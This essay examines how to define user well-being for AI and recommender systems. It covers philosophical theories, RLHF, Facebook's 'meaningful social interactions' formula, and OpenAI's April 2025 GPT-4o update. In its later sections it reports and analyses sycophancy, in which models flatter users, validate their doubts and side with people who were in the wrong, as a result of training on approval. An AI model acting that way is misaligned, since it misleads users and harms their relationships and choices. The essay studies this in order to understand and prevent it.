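# Defining user well-being for AI systems: fixed objectives and adaptive processes

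## Two ways to define a user's well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful to them or pleases them for a moment. "Flourishing" is well-being understood broadly, to include health, relationships, meaning, character and the use of one's abilities. Philosophers have argued about well-being since antiquity, and economists and psychologists have tried to measure it. Many people now spend part of each day using software that adjusts to them individually. Recommender systems choose the posts and videos they see, and AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks. Developers who want these systems to be good for their users need some account of what is good for those users.

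One approach is to define well-being in advance, as a measure that the system then tries to maximize. This is a fixed objective, even if the system has to estimate how a particular person is doing on it. The alternative is an adaptive process, in which people keep revising what counts as well-being while they and the system change each other. The arguments about both approaches long predate computers.

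### What makes a life go well

A man is using a running app to train for a marathon. He dislikes most of the runs, but he badly wants to finish the race. His knees are getting worse. Is the training good for him?

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry explains. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured pleasures by how long they last and how intense they are. By that measure, the dull mornings and sore knees probably outweigh the runner's few hours of pride, so the runner should stop.

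The standard objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined an "experience machine". A person plugged into it for life would have whatever experiences they found most enjoyable, such as writing a great novel, without knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. If he is right, a life can feel perfect and still lack something. Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure when they value activities for their own sake, so hedonism itself can explain why the machine repels us. The entry treats the dispute as open and criticizes dismissing hedonism because of this one example.

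Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. They can say that the machine leaves the desire to write a novel unfulfilled, and that the training is good for the runner because he most wants to finish the race. Their difficulty is that wants can be manufactured. Derek Parfit imagined a drug, free and always available, that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. A person who takes it satisfies one more desire each day. If satisfying more desires made a life better, everyone would have a reason to start taking the drug.

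The theory can be repaired, but each repair raises new problems. One repair gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole, including the desire not to be an addict. But a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood may prefer to stay only because he has no idea what a gardener's life would be like. Another repair therefore counts the desires a person would have if fully informed. John Rawls described a difficult case for this version, in which a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her. Others conclude that desire theorists have the order wrong, since we want things because we think they are good. Each repair also makes it harder to infer a person's well-being from their behaviour.

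On an objective list theory, certain things, typically including knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not they enjoy or want them. If health and achievement are on the list, the damage to the runner's knees counts against the training however he feels about it, and the theorist has to weigh it against the finished marathon. Critics commonly complain that such lists are élitist. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length report from Google DeepMind, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) ask who gets to write the list and whether anyone may set aside a person's preferences because they don't match it. Some list theorists answer with a hybrid view, on which an item benefits a person only if that person also enjoys or wants it, while others add autonomy to the list.

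The complaint reflects a worry about paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choices for that person's own good. A theory of well-being does not by itself justify paternalism. Someone can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still think that nobody may interfere with how others live, a position close to John Stuart Mill's on some readings. Keeping a theory of well-being separate from paternalism is harder in software, because a system that maximizes a measure of well-being is already acting on that measure. How far it steers the user depends on what else the developer builds in.

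### From a theory to a number

A machine cannot maximize "a good life" until someone defines it as a quantity. Economists, who did this first, came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people. They inferred these preferences from people's choices and called them revealed preferences.

A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the best action is the one with the highest average across its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose the runner's utility is 10 for finishing the marathon, 0 for staying at home and −20 for a lasting injury. If the chance of injury is one in four, running is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5, so he should run. If it is one in two, running is worth −5, so he should stay at home. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that any preferences that obey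 certain axioms of rationality can be represented this way. The utility function represents the runner's preferences but not his reasons for them.

A reward function is the score that a learning system is trained to maximize. In practice, the score usually depends on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the developer cares about. Nakao (2024), in *What Should Be Considered to Support well-being with AI*, describes a running app that sends a reminder to anyone who has not run for a while and awards badges for distance, speed and frequency. These measures are plausible proxies for a healthy life, but Nakao, who used the app, injured a leg and needed rehabilitation in hospital.

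A proxy has construct validity when it relates closely to the unobservable thing it stands for. Gabriel and colleagues note that proxies that are easier to measure are often less valid. Income, for example, is easy to record but a poor guide to how satisfied people are with their lives. Even health can be a weak proxy. In one study they cite, of people towards the end of life, current illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported well-being. They add that most existing measures rely on correlations, which may break down once someone intervenes based on them.

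Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a way to get a reward function without writing one by hand. A language model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a human rater picks the best one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward function that gives high scores to the kind of answer raters choose. They then train the model to produce answers that score well.

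To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the usual one, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The probability that a person makes choice *c* grows exponentially with the expected utility of *c*. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks what is better by their own standards. If one answer is better than another by one unit of utility, a rater with β = 0 picks it half the time, a rater with β = 1 about 73% of the time, and a rater with β = 5 more than 99% of the time.

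In this formula, only the product of β and U affects the choices. The same data could therefore come from a person who reliably pursues what they value or from a person with the opposite values who reliably acts against them. People would rule out the second explanation using common sense, which the data don't contain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even a preference for simpler explanations fails to exclude ones like the second.

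Their broader objection is that such reward functions treat a person's preferences as static, complete and independent of context. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the same objection to current methods, which it says still treat preferences as uniform across people and unchanging. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that preferences mix a person's values with other signals. Welfare economists have tried to filter out those signals, for instance by discounting choices made under addiction, but they need a standard for which choices count, and a list of preferences doesn't provide one. A rater may also approve of an answer that doesn't benefit the user. Training on approval is known to produce sycophancy, which is agreement or praise that the evidence doesn't justify.

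### The good life as something a person authors

Everything so far assumes that well-being is a result that a good enough system could bring about if someone described it correctly. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree*, an essay from an organization that trains technologists to build AI for human flourishing, rejects this assumption. It starts from Mill's remark that human nature is less like a machine built to a model than like a tree, which has to grow from its own inward forces. Drawing on Mill and Aristotle, the essay argues that flourishing is an activity that people have to direct and sustain themselves. A system that made every right choice for someone might give them a pleasant, even enviable life, but on this view they would not be flourishing. A better objective or more data would not change that, because the system would still be making their choices for them.

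Much of the essay concerns nudges, which arrange options to steer people without forbidding anything. Defenders say that nudges leave people free because anyone can choose otherwise. Cosmos Institute replies that autonomy also involves reflecting on one's own wants, as a smoker does when he wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't. A good-enough suggestion at the top of the screen makes people less likely to start reflecting. Personalized nudges in every application a person uses are also much harder to ignore than a single nudge such as a salad bar.

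An obvious response is to write autonomy into the objective. The essay considers a proposal of this general type from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The machine's only goal would be to realize human values, but it would start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them mainly from human behaviour. Cosmos Institute finds this circular, because earlier systems may already have shaped the wants that behaviour reflects. It also objects that behaviour shows who a person has been, while character develops in the gap between that and who they are trying to become. It grants that a machine does more for autonomy if it admits uncertainty and hands judgment back to the user.

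Whether to accept this argument depends on how much of a good life has to be one's own doing. A hedonist will reject the premise that any of it must be, and a list theorist who cares about health may too, since a vaccine works no matter who chose it. The claim that nudges weaken deliberation is partly empirical, but the essay supports it with argument and examples, not measurements. The essay's practical demands are more modest than its philosophy. An assistant should make its influence visible, for instance by showing the options it passed over. Users should be able to leave with their data, and should have to approve changes that affect their deeper commitments.

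The capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began to develop around 1980, also emphasizes what people do for themselves, but it grew out of work on poverty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines functionings as the "doings and beings" that a person achieves, such as being well nourished or educated, and capabilities as the real opportunities to achieve them. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be in the same physical state, but only the person who is fasting could eat. A capability also requires more than formal permission. A citizen who has no transport and whose polling station is 200 kilometres away has the right to vote but not the capability. Similarly, a user may be free to leave an app but have no real opportunity to do so if it holds years of their records.

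Sen distrusted reports of satisfaction because people who live with deprivation often stop wanting what they cannot expect to get, and may then sincerely say that they are content. Wants that have shrunk or shifted to fit a person's circumstances are called adaptive preferences, and satisfying them may not make the person better off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* quotes Sen's examples, which include the landless labourer and the overworked domestic servant. A machine that learned its goal from what such people ask for would learn to give them very little. The self-authorship argument has the same problem, because a person's considered approval of their own life can also adapt to their circumstances.

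Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the approach alongside him, disagree about what to do next. Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play, and argues that every government owes each person a minimum level of all ten. Critics have called the list paternalistic and suspected that it reflects the values of a modern American liberal. She answers that arguing for the list is separate from adopting it, which citizens should decide through democratic debate. She also wants governments to secure the opportunity to exercise these capabilities without requiring anyone to use it, so people remain free to fast for religious reasons.

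Sen refuses to fix a list. He thinks a list drawn up by philosophers leaves no room for values people may come to have, and that the people concerned should settle the matter by public reasoning. They need not agree completely. Suppose four groups would weight literacy, relative to health, at ½, ⅓, ¼ and ⅕. All four must still prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health, because each gives health more weight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records the standard criticism that, without a justified list, it is hard to say what a just society should aim at or where it falls short.

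### What stays fixed and what may change

The word "adaptive" causes much of the confusion in this area. A video feed that updates after every click adapts constantly, but if the company has decided that the feed should maximize viewing time, its goal hasn't changed. The running app can illustrate three arrangements that discussions often merge.

Russell's proposal keeps the target fixed but lets the estimate of it change. An app built this way would start with an uncertain estimate of how much its user values speed, health or company, and would update it based on what he does. After his injury, it might lower its estimate of how much he values long runs. New evidence changes the estimate, but not the developer's decision about what the app should estimate and maximize.

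**A target that can be revised.** Nakao wants users to be able to change what the app pursues as healthy living after its release, through settings or through shared editing of the kind that open-source projects and Wikipedia use. Nakao's reason is that the app's responses change the user's behaviour, which changes the app's responses in turn, and no developer can predict where this will lead over months or years. A runner who decides that he now runs to see his friends has replaced his old goal rather than supplied better evidence about it. Developers then have to work out whether such a change of mind is the user's own or was produced by the app, a question that a fixed target lets them postpone.

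The app would follow rules on how it may influence the runner, with no measure of his well-being to maximize. It would have to show why it sends a reminder, avoid exploiting his fear of losing a badge, and let him leave easily. The demands for visible influence and realistic exit fit this arrangement. The alternative that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose also largely fits. They propose that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A system can follow all such rules while its user's life goes badly. The rules also assume a view of what is good for people, since whoever writes them has to think that some kinds of influence are worse for people than others.

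A developer can combine these, for instance by letting a system pursue a fixed target only within rules on influence.

### What a developer has to decide

In the well-being chapter of the DeepMind report, Gabriel and colleagues hold that assistants should not harm their users' well-being, but they remain agnostic on whether assistants should try to raise it across the board. They ask whether an assistant should help people meet basic needs or also help them flourish. Designers can settle this question without noticing when they choose a measure. The U-index, for example, records how much time a person spends in an unpleasant state, so a designer who adopts it has already put reducing misery ahead of increasing happiness. Questionnaires pose a different problem because people from different cultures may interpret the same question or scale differently. Gabriel and colleagues advise developers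 to state which conception of well-being they are using and not to impose one conception on everybody.

An assistant could draw on data from wearable sensors, phone records, conversations or self-reported happiness. Using more sources makes it less likely that one bad proxy will dominate, but it also gives a company an intimate record of each user's life. The report suggests starting with a rich set of proxies, revising them through participatory and democratic mechanisms, monitoring what happens when a system optimizes for them, and protecting privacy throughout.

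Preferences are the most problematic. People want inconsistent things, some have no strong preferences, and some cannot put theirs into words. An assistant that has access only to a user's revealed preferences, and not to those the user would hold after informed reflection, may serve short-term wishes at the expense of the user's long-term good. The authors think this is especially likely when a company makes money from immediate gratification. A partial remedy they mention is to offer the user a choice of plans with different trade-offs. They regard how to balance short-term wishes and long-term well-being as one of the most important open questions in assistant design.

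The chapter also warns that users may adapt to the assistant so much that the original measure of well-being stops being informative. A 2008 search engine study cited in the report gives a small example. The researchers compared the engine with versions they had deliberately made worse, and people using those versions found what they were looking for just as often. They had changed how they searched to make up for the faults, but the success rate did not reflect this change.

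## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, changed the goal of the teams behind the News Feed, the site's personalized stream of posts, from helping users find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", as Fortune (2018) reported. Later that month he wrote that Facebook should be good for people's well-being as well as fun, according to AOL's *Facebook will focus on meaningful connections, Mark Zuckerberg says* (2018). Inside the company, the goal became a points system called MSI, short for "meaningful social interactions". Its details became public in 2021 through internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee.

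### From research to points

A month before the announcement, Facebook researchers Ginsberg and Burke (2017) described the science behind it in *Hard Questions*. They distinguished passive use, such as scrolling through posts, from active use, such as messaging friends or commenting on their posts. In one experiment, University of Michigan students who had to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who had to post or talk to friends there. In a study by Facebook and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages, comments and posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The link was stronger when they talked with close friends.

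These findings support the fairly narrow claim that people tend to feel better when they interact with others they care about. Ginsberg and Burke wrote that broadcasting status updates wasn't enough, and that people had to interact one-on-one. They also cited a study from UC San Diego and Yale in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, though nobody knew why. None of this research shows that people benefit from long arguments under strangers' posts.

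Facebook also had a business reason to act. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017. Employees feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook.

According to Metz's CNN report based on the same documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a team worked out the points in little more than a month. The team surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also drew on experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts their authors would write. The points therefore partly reflected what keeps people posting, which isn't the same as what is good for them.

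| Interaction | Points at launch |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 according to Metz; Hagey and Horwitz give 5 for a reply to an invite and 30 for an RSVP |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

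Suppose a woman writes that her father is home from hospital. Her friends respond with 60 likes, 10 "love" reactions and 4 significant comments. If the multiplier for friends is 1, her post earns 60 + 50 + 120 = 230 points. A news page claims that newcomers are ruining the local schools. Strangers respond with 20 likes, 40 "angry" reactions, 20 plain reshares and 50 significant comments, most of them insults. That comes to 20 + 200 + 100 + 1,500 = 1,820 points, or 546 after the discount for strangers, which is still more than twice the score of the woman's post.

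The comments account for most of the difference. A comment needs at least five words to count as significant, so "You are a complete idiot" qualifies and "So happy for you" does not. The calculation does not depend on whether the people involved were glad of the exchange.

Facebook had to rank posts before it knew how each user would respond. In *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*, Mosseri (2018), who then ran the News Feed, explained that the system predicted how likely a user was to comment on or share a story, and combined such predictions into a score. If the system weighted its predictions by the points above, a 2% chance of a significant comment was worth as much as a 60% chance of a like. A post could therefore score well by provoking comments from a small minority of the people who saw it.

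### What Facebook's researchers found

The change largely worked by the company's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, comments declined more slowly and, for the most part, more people used Facebook each day. The documents are less clear about time spent. In the August tests, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a November 2019 research note that Metz describes lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that increased.

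Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. Peretti had an interest in blaming the algorithm because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, but Facebook's analysts found that posts linking to BuzzFeed did get more clicks when they drew more negative comments. They found the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and domains.

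Political parties adapted too. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and the parties might have become more negative without the change. But data scientists also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and in 2019 they found that posts that drew "angry" reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, according to Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing a Washington Post investigation.

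Facebook's staff proposed several fixes. Part of the algorithm boosted posts that people were likely to keep commenting on and sharing from one user to the next. In the spring of 2020, the company reduced this boost for civic and health information after early tests showed that this limited the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. She told colleagues that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had adopted MSI two years earlier as a way to improve well-being, but its staff now had to show that a proposed improvement would not reduce MSI too much.

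Facebook had already lowered the value of the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points, and later in 2020 it cut the value to zero. The staff who proposed the cut had discussed with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". Data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before. This is good evidence that the company didn't need at least one harmful part of the formula, even for its own purposes. The cut left the largest weights unchanged, and the post about schools in the example above would still earn 486 points.

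Facebook disputed much of the coverage. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", since ranking had always considered likes, comments and shares, and that the company had tested three versions before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization. In Facebook's public reply, *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of selective quotation and denied that the company ignored inconvenient research. He added that research on social media and well-being was still early and far from settled. That was a fair point, but Facebook had redesigned its main product based on that research.

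Facebook has repeatedly revised the weights it used in 2018, and in August 2021 it announced wider tests of a feed that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, but it doesn't prescribe what a feed should maximize.

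### When people do what they don't want to do

Even if Facebook had cared only about making its users happy, it could still have gone wrong, because platforms infer what people want from what they do, according to *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022). In the paper's example, a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may decide the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

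Boltzmann rationality assumes that even the least reliable person picks the better of two options half the time, but the guest may make the worse choice with almost every chip.

To capture this, Kleinberg and colleagues divide the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The forward-looking self decides whether to open the app, and whether to stay when the impulsive self has lost interest. They treat the forward-looking self's preferences as what the person really wants.

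An item is worth $\bar v$ on average to the forward-looking self, and the time it takes would be worth *W* if spent elsewhere. After each item, the forward-looking self still wants more with probability *q*. An item hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*, which the authors call "moreishness". If the person visits, their expected benefit *S* and the expected number of items they look at, *T*, are:

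$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The terms with *q* cover the time when the person wants to be on the app. The terms with *p* cover the time after they have had enough but keep scrolling. This extra scrolling lengthens the session but leaves the person worse off. If the expected benefit is below zero, they don't open the app.

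If $\bar v$ = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the person wants ten items on average. If nothing hooks the impulsive self, they look at ten items and gain 10 × 0.5 = 5. If *p* rises to 0.8, they look at 14 items, but the last four waste their time and the gain falls to 1. A better feed that made them want 14 items without hooking them would produce a session of the same length, with a gain of 7. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these two feeds apart.

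If *p* keeps rising, the session reaches its maximum of 15 items at *p* = 5/6, where the gain is zero. Beyond that point the person quits. A platform that made its content steadily more moreish would see engagement climb until users suddenly left. In an internal training video that Hagey and Horwitz describe, a Facebook employee argued that "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." People in the model do leave when the app is bad for them, but those who stay may be getting almost nothing from it.

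Content that hooks people can also be more valuable to them, in which case engagement and benefit rise together up to a point. The paper therefore doesn't conclude that platforms should make everything dull. Whether a platform has passed that point depends on its content, so the platform needs evidence other than users' behaviour to find out. The model also depends on a judgment about whether to believe the user's impulsive self or the self that plans. Someone who thinks that people plan too much and enjoy too little might side with the impulsive self. Because the model keeps the user's tastes constant, it leaves out a platform's incentive to change users so that they score higher.

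### Asking users what they want to see

Researchers can also gather evidence by asking users directly. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The algorithm at Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger and so on. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order on what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

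The researchers reported the differences between the feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings varied in the chronological feed. Tweets that the algorithm selected expressed more anger (0.47), were more partisan (0.24) and were more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24). They also made readers feel worse about those opponents (−0.17). Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But when asked, participants barely preferred the algorithm's tweets overall (0.06), and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (−0.18).

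The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by re-ranking each person's roughly twenty tweets according to their answers. The top ten were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's choices, mainly because people had rejected tweets from the other side. Hostility towards their own side fell, while hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced it without showing people more from their own side, but it also added the researchers' own goal to what users had asked for.

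The simulated feed's choices were limited because the algorithm had already selected about half of the tweets. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they reported immediate reactions, which may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of feed algorithms on users' hostility to the other party, measured between two weeks and three months after the study began. They also did not ask whether seeing a tweet was good for the person. Answers about what people want to see may be more considered than clicks, but they are still a form of approval, like the ratings people give chatbots' responses.

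### Four weeks without Facebook

A more direct test is to take the platform away and see how people's lives change. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, ran such a trial before the American midterm elections of November 2018, when the new ranking system was in use. They recruited people who spent at least 15 minutes a day on Facebook, according to Stanford Magazine. According to the working paper of the same title, they asked 2,844 users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate and checked that its members had done so.

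The people who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. They also reported higher well-being, and many continued to use Facebook less after the trial ended.

Participants wanted an average of $180 to give up Facebook for a month, Allcott told the American Economic Association. After a month without it, people lowered their valuation by only $14 to $18. These prices are hard to interpret because they suggest that users gain a great deal from Facebook, while reported well-being suggests that the average user was better off without it.

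A hedonist can say that people overestimate how much they will miss Facebook, and the fall in price suggests that some did. A desire theorist can answer that people want to follow the news and keep up with friends even if it doesn't make them happier, and participants did say they missed the site. The trial can't settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about what well-being is. The trial also can't isolate the effect of the MSI formula, since participants gave up everything else on Facebook too. Most of their friends stayed on the site, so the results may not predict what would happen if everyone left at once.

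### What a platform cannot see

Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, doubt that any measure of what users do on a platform can stand in for their well-being. They asked whether each of the eight criteria in a standard internet addiction questionnaire would show up in a company's engagement data. Only two probably would: needing increasing time online to feel satisfied, and repeatedly failing to cut down. The data would not show whether someone had put a job or relationship at risk, lied to their family about their use, or gone online to escape guilt or anxiety. Even a clear pattern can mislead, since someone who returns after a week away may be struggling to quit or may have been travelling.

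Docherty and Biega's deeper objection is that much of a person's well-being depends on income, housing, childcare, discrimination and other conditions that no user metric captures. Some research suggests that people under stress play games excessively to cope. An app that made them play less would take away their way of coping without reducing the stress. Docherty and Biega argue that when companies talk about "time well spent", they turn a social problem into a matter of self-control and make each user responsible for it.

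The deactivation trial limits this argument. Because participants were randomly assigned to leave Facebook or stay, the two groups should have been similar in income, housing and family stress, yet the people who left reported higher well-being. A platform can therefore affect people's lives independently of those other factors, and researchers can detect the effect by asking people about their lives. But the trial compared averages. A month off Facebook might help someone with friends nearby and isolate someone who is housebound, and a feed that maximized average well-being would treat them alike.

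A company could try to tell such people apart by collecting data about their health, moods and homes. Docherty and Biega reject this as too invasive. They would rather have users and communities help decide what counts as well-being on a platform, though they worry that this gives people work they didn't ask for and leaves the causes of inequality in place. They also want designers to consider not building a product when the risks are too high.

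## The ChatGPT update trained on user approval

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, which shows what they like more directly than the comments and reshares that Facebook counted. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings in a new way to train GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after it had reached all users.

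### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI first explained the episode on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal answers, then trains it to score well on several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, and the weighted mix is a fixed objective.

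The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of a user, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

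Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discourages it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it.

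The only warning came from expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model. Some reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

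The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. The newsletter Interconnects points out that odd models are common and that testers can convince themselves a model is good or bad. But the A/B test was weaker evidence than OpenAI took it to be. A model rewarded for thumbs-ups will probably do well in a test that counts thumbs-ups, whether or not its advice is good. The testers' impressions were vague, but independent of the training signal.

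The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

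OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also admitted that it had not made personal advice a primary focus, although many more people were asking for it than a year before.

### Why approval rewards agreement

A woman tells a chatbot that she skipped her sister's wedding after an argument about money, and asks whether she was right. The chatbot could say that she was, because she has to protect herself. It could also say that she had reason to be angry, but that her sister is probably hurt and a phone call might help.

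Suppose that 90% of people in her position would give the agreeable answer a thumbs-up, and 60% would give one to the candid answer. Suppose also that the primary reward signal, which reflects accuracy and the company's guidelines, gives the agreeable answer 0.5 and the candid one 0.8. If *w* is the weight on user approval, the total rewards are:

$$R_{\text{agreeable}} = 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w \qquad\qquad R_{\text{candid}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.6w$$

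With *w* = 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.76 to 0.58. With *w* = 0.6, the agreeable answer wins by 0.74 to 0.68. The numbers are invented, but they show how a developer can unintentionally produce sycophancy by changing only the balance between users' tastes and the primary signal.

Training then makes the kind of answer that scored best more likely. In the next round the model agrees a little more often, and its most agreeable answers again score best, so it learns to flatter people without anyone instructing it to.

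The woman's rating can't correct this, because she gives it before she knows what will happen between her and her sister. Her sister, who has the most to gain from the candid answer, doesn't rate it at all. Ratings work better when users can check the answer. Someone who asks for code will soon find out if it fails, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Approval is therefore a reasonable proxy for the quality of some of ChatGPT's work, but a poor one for the quality of its personal advice. In a letter to Science quoted by Simanaitis (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of this kind of training.

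### What agreement does to people in a dispute

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) begins by measuring how common sycophancy is. The researchers gave 11 models from several companies 11,587 prompts in which people asked for advice or described something they had done or planned to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The community had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every one of these cases, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

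These rates need careful interpretation because, for the advice questions, the researchers counted only answers that took an explicit position, 885 out of 3,027 for the median model. For the Reddit posts, they made the models give only a verdict, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. The models still affirmed users more than humans did under other ways of counting. The preprint also shows that the GPT-4o version they tested dated from November 2024, before the April update. Sycophancy was therefore already common in the model, and OpenAI could not have removed it just by going back to an earlier version.

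The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take one side or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the approving reply, on scales from 1 to 7, with 95% confidence intervals.

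| | Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | Imagined dispute, supposed author varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
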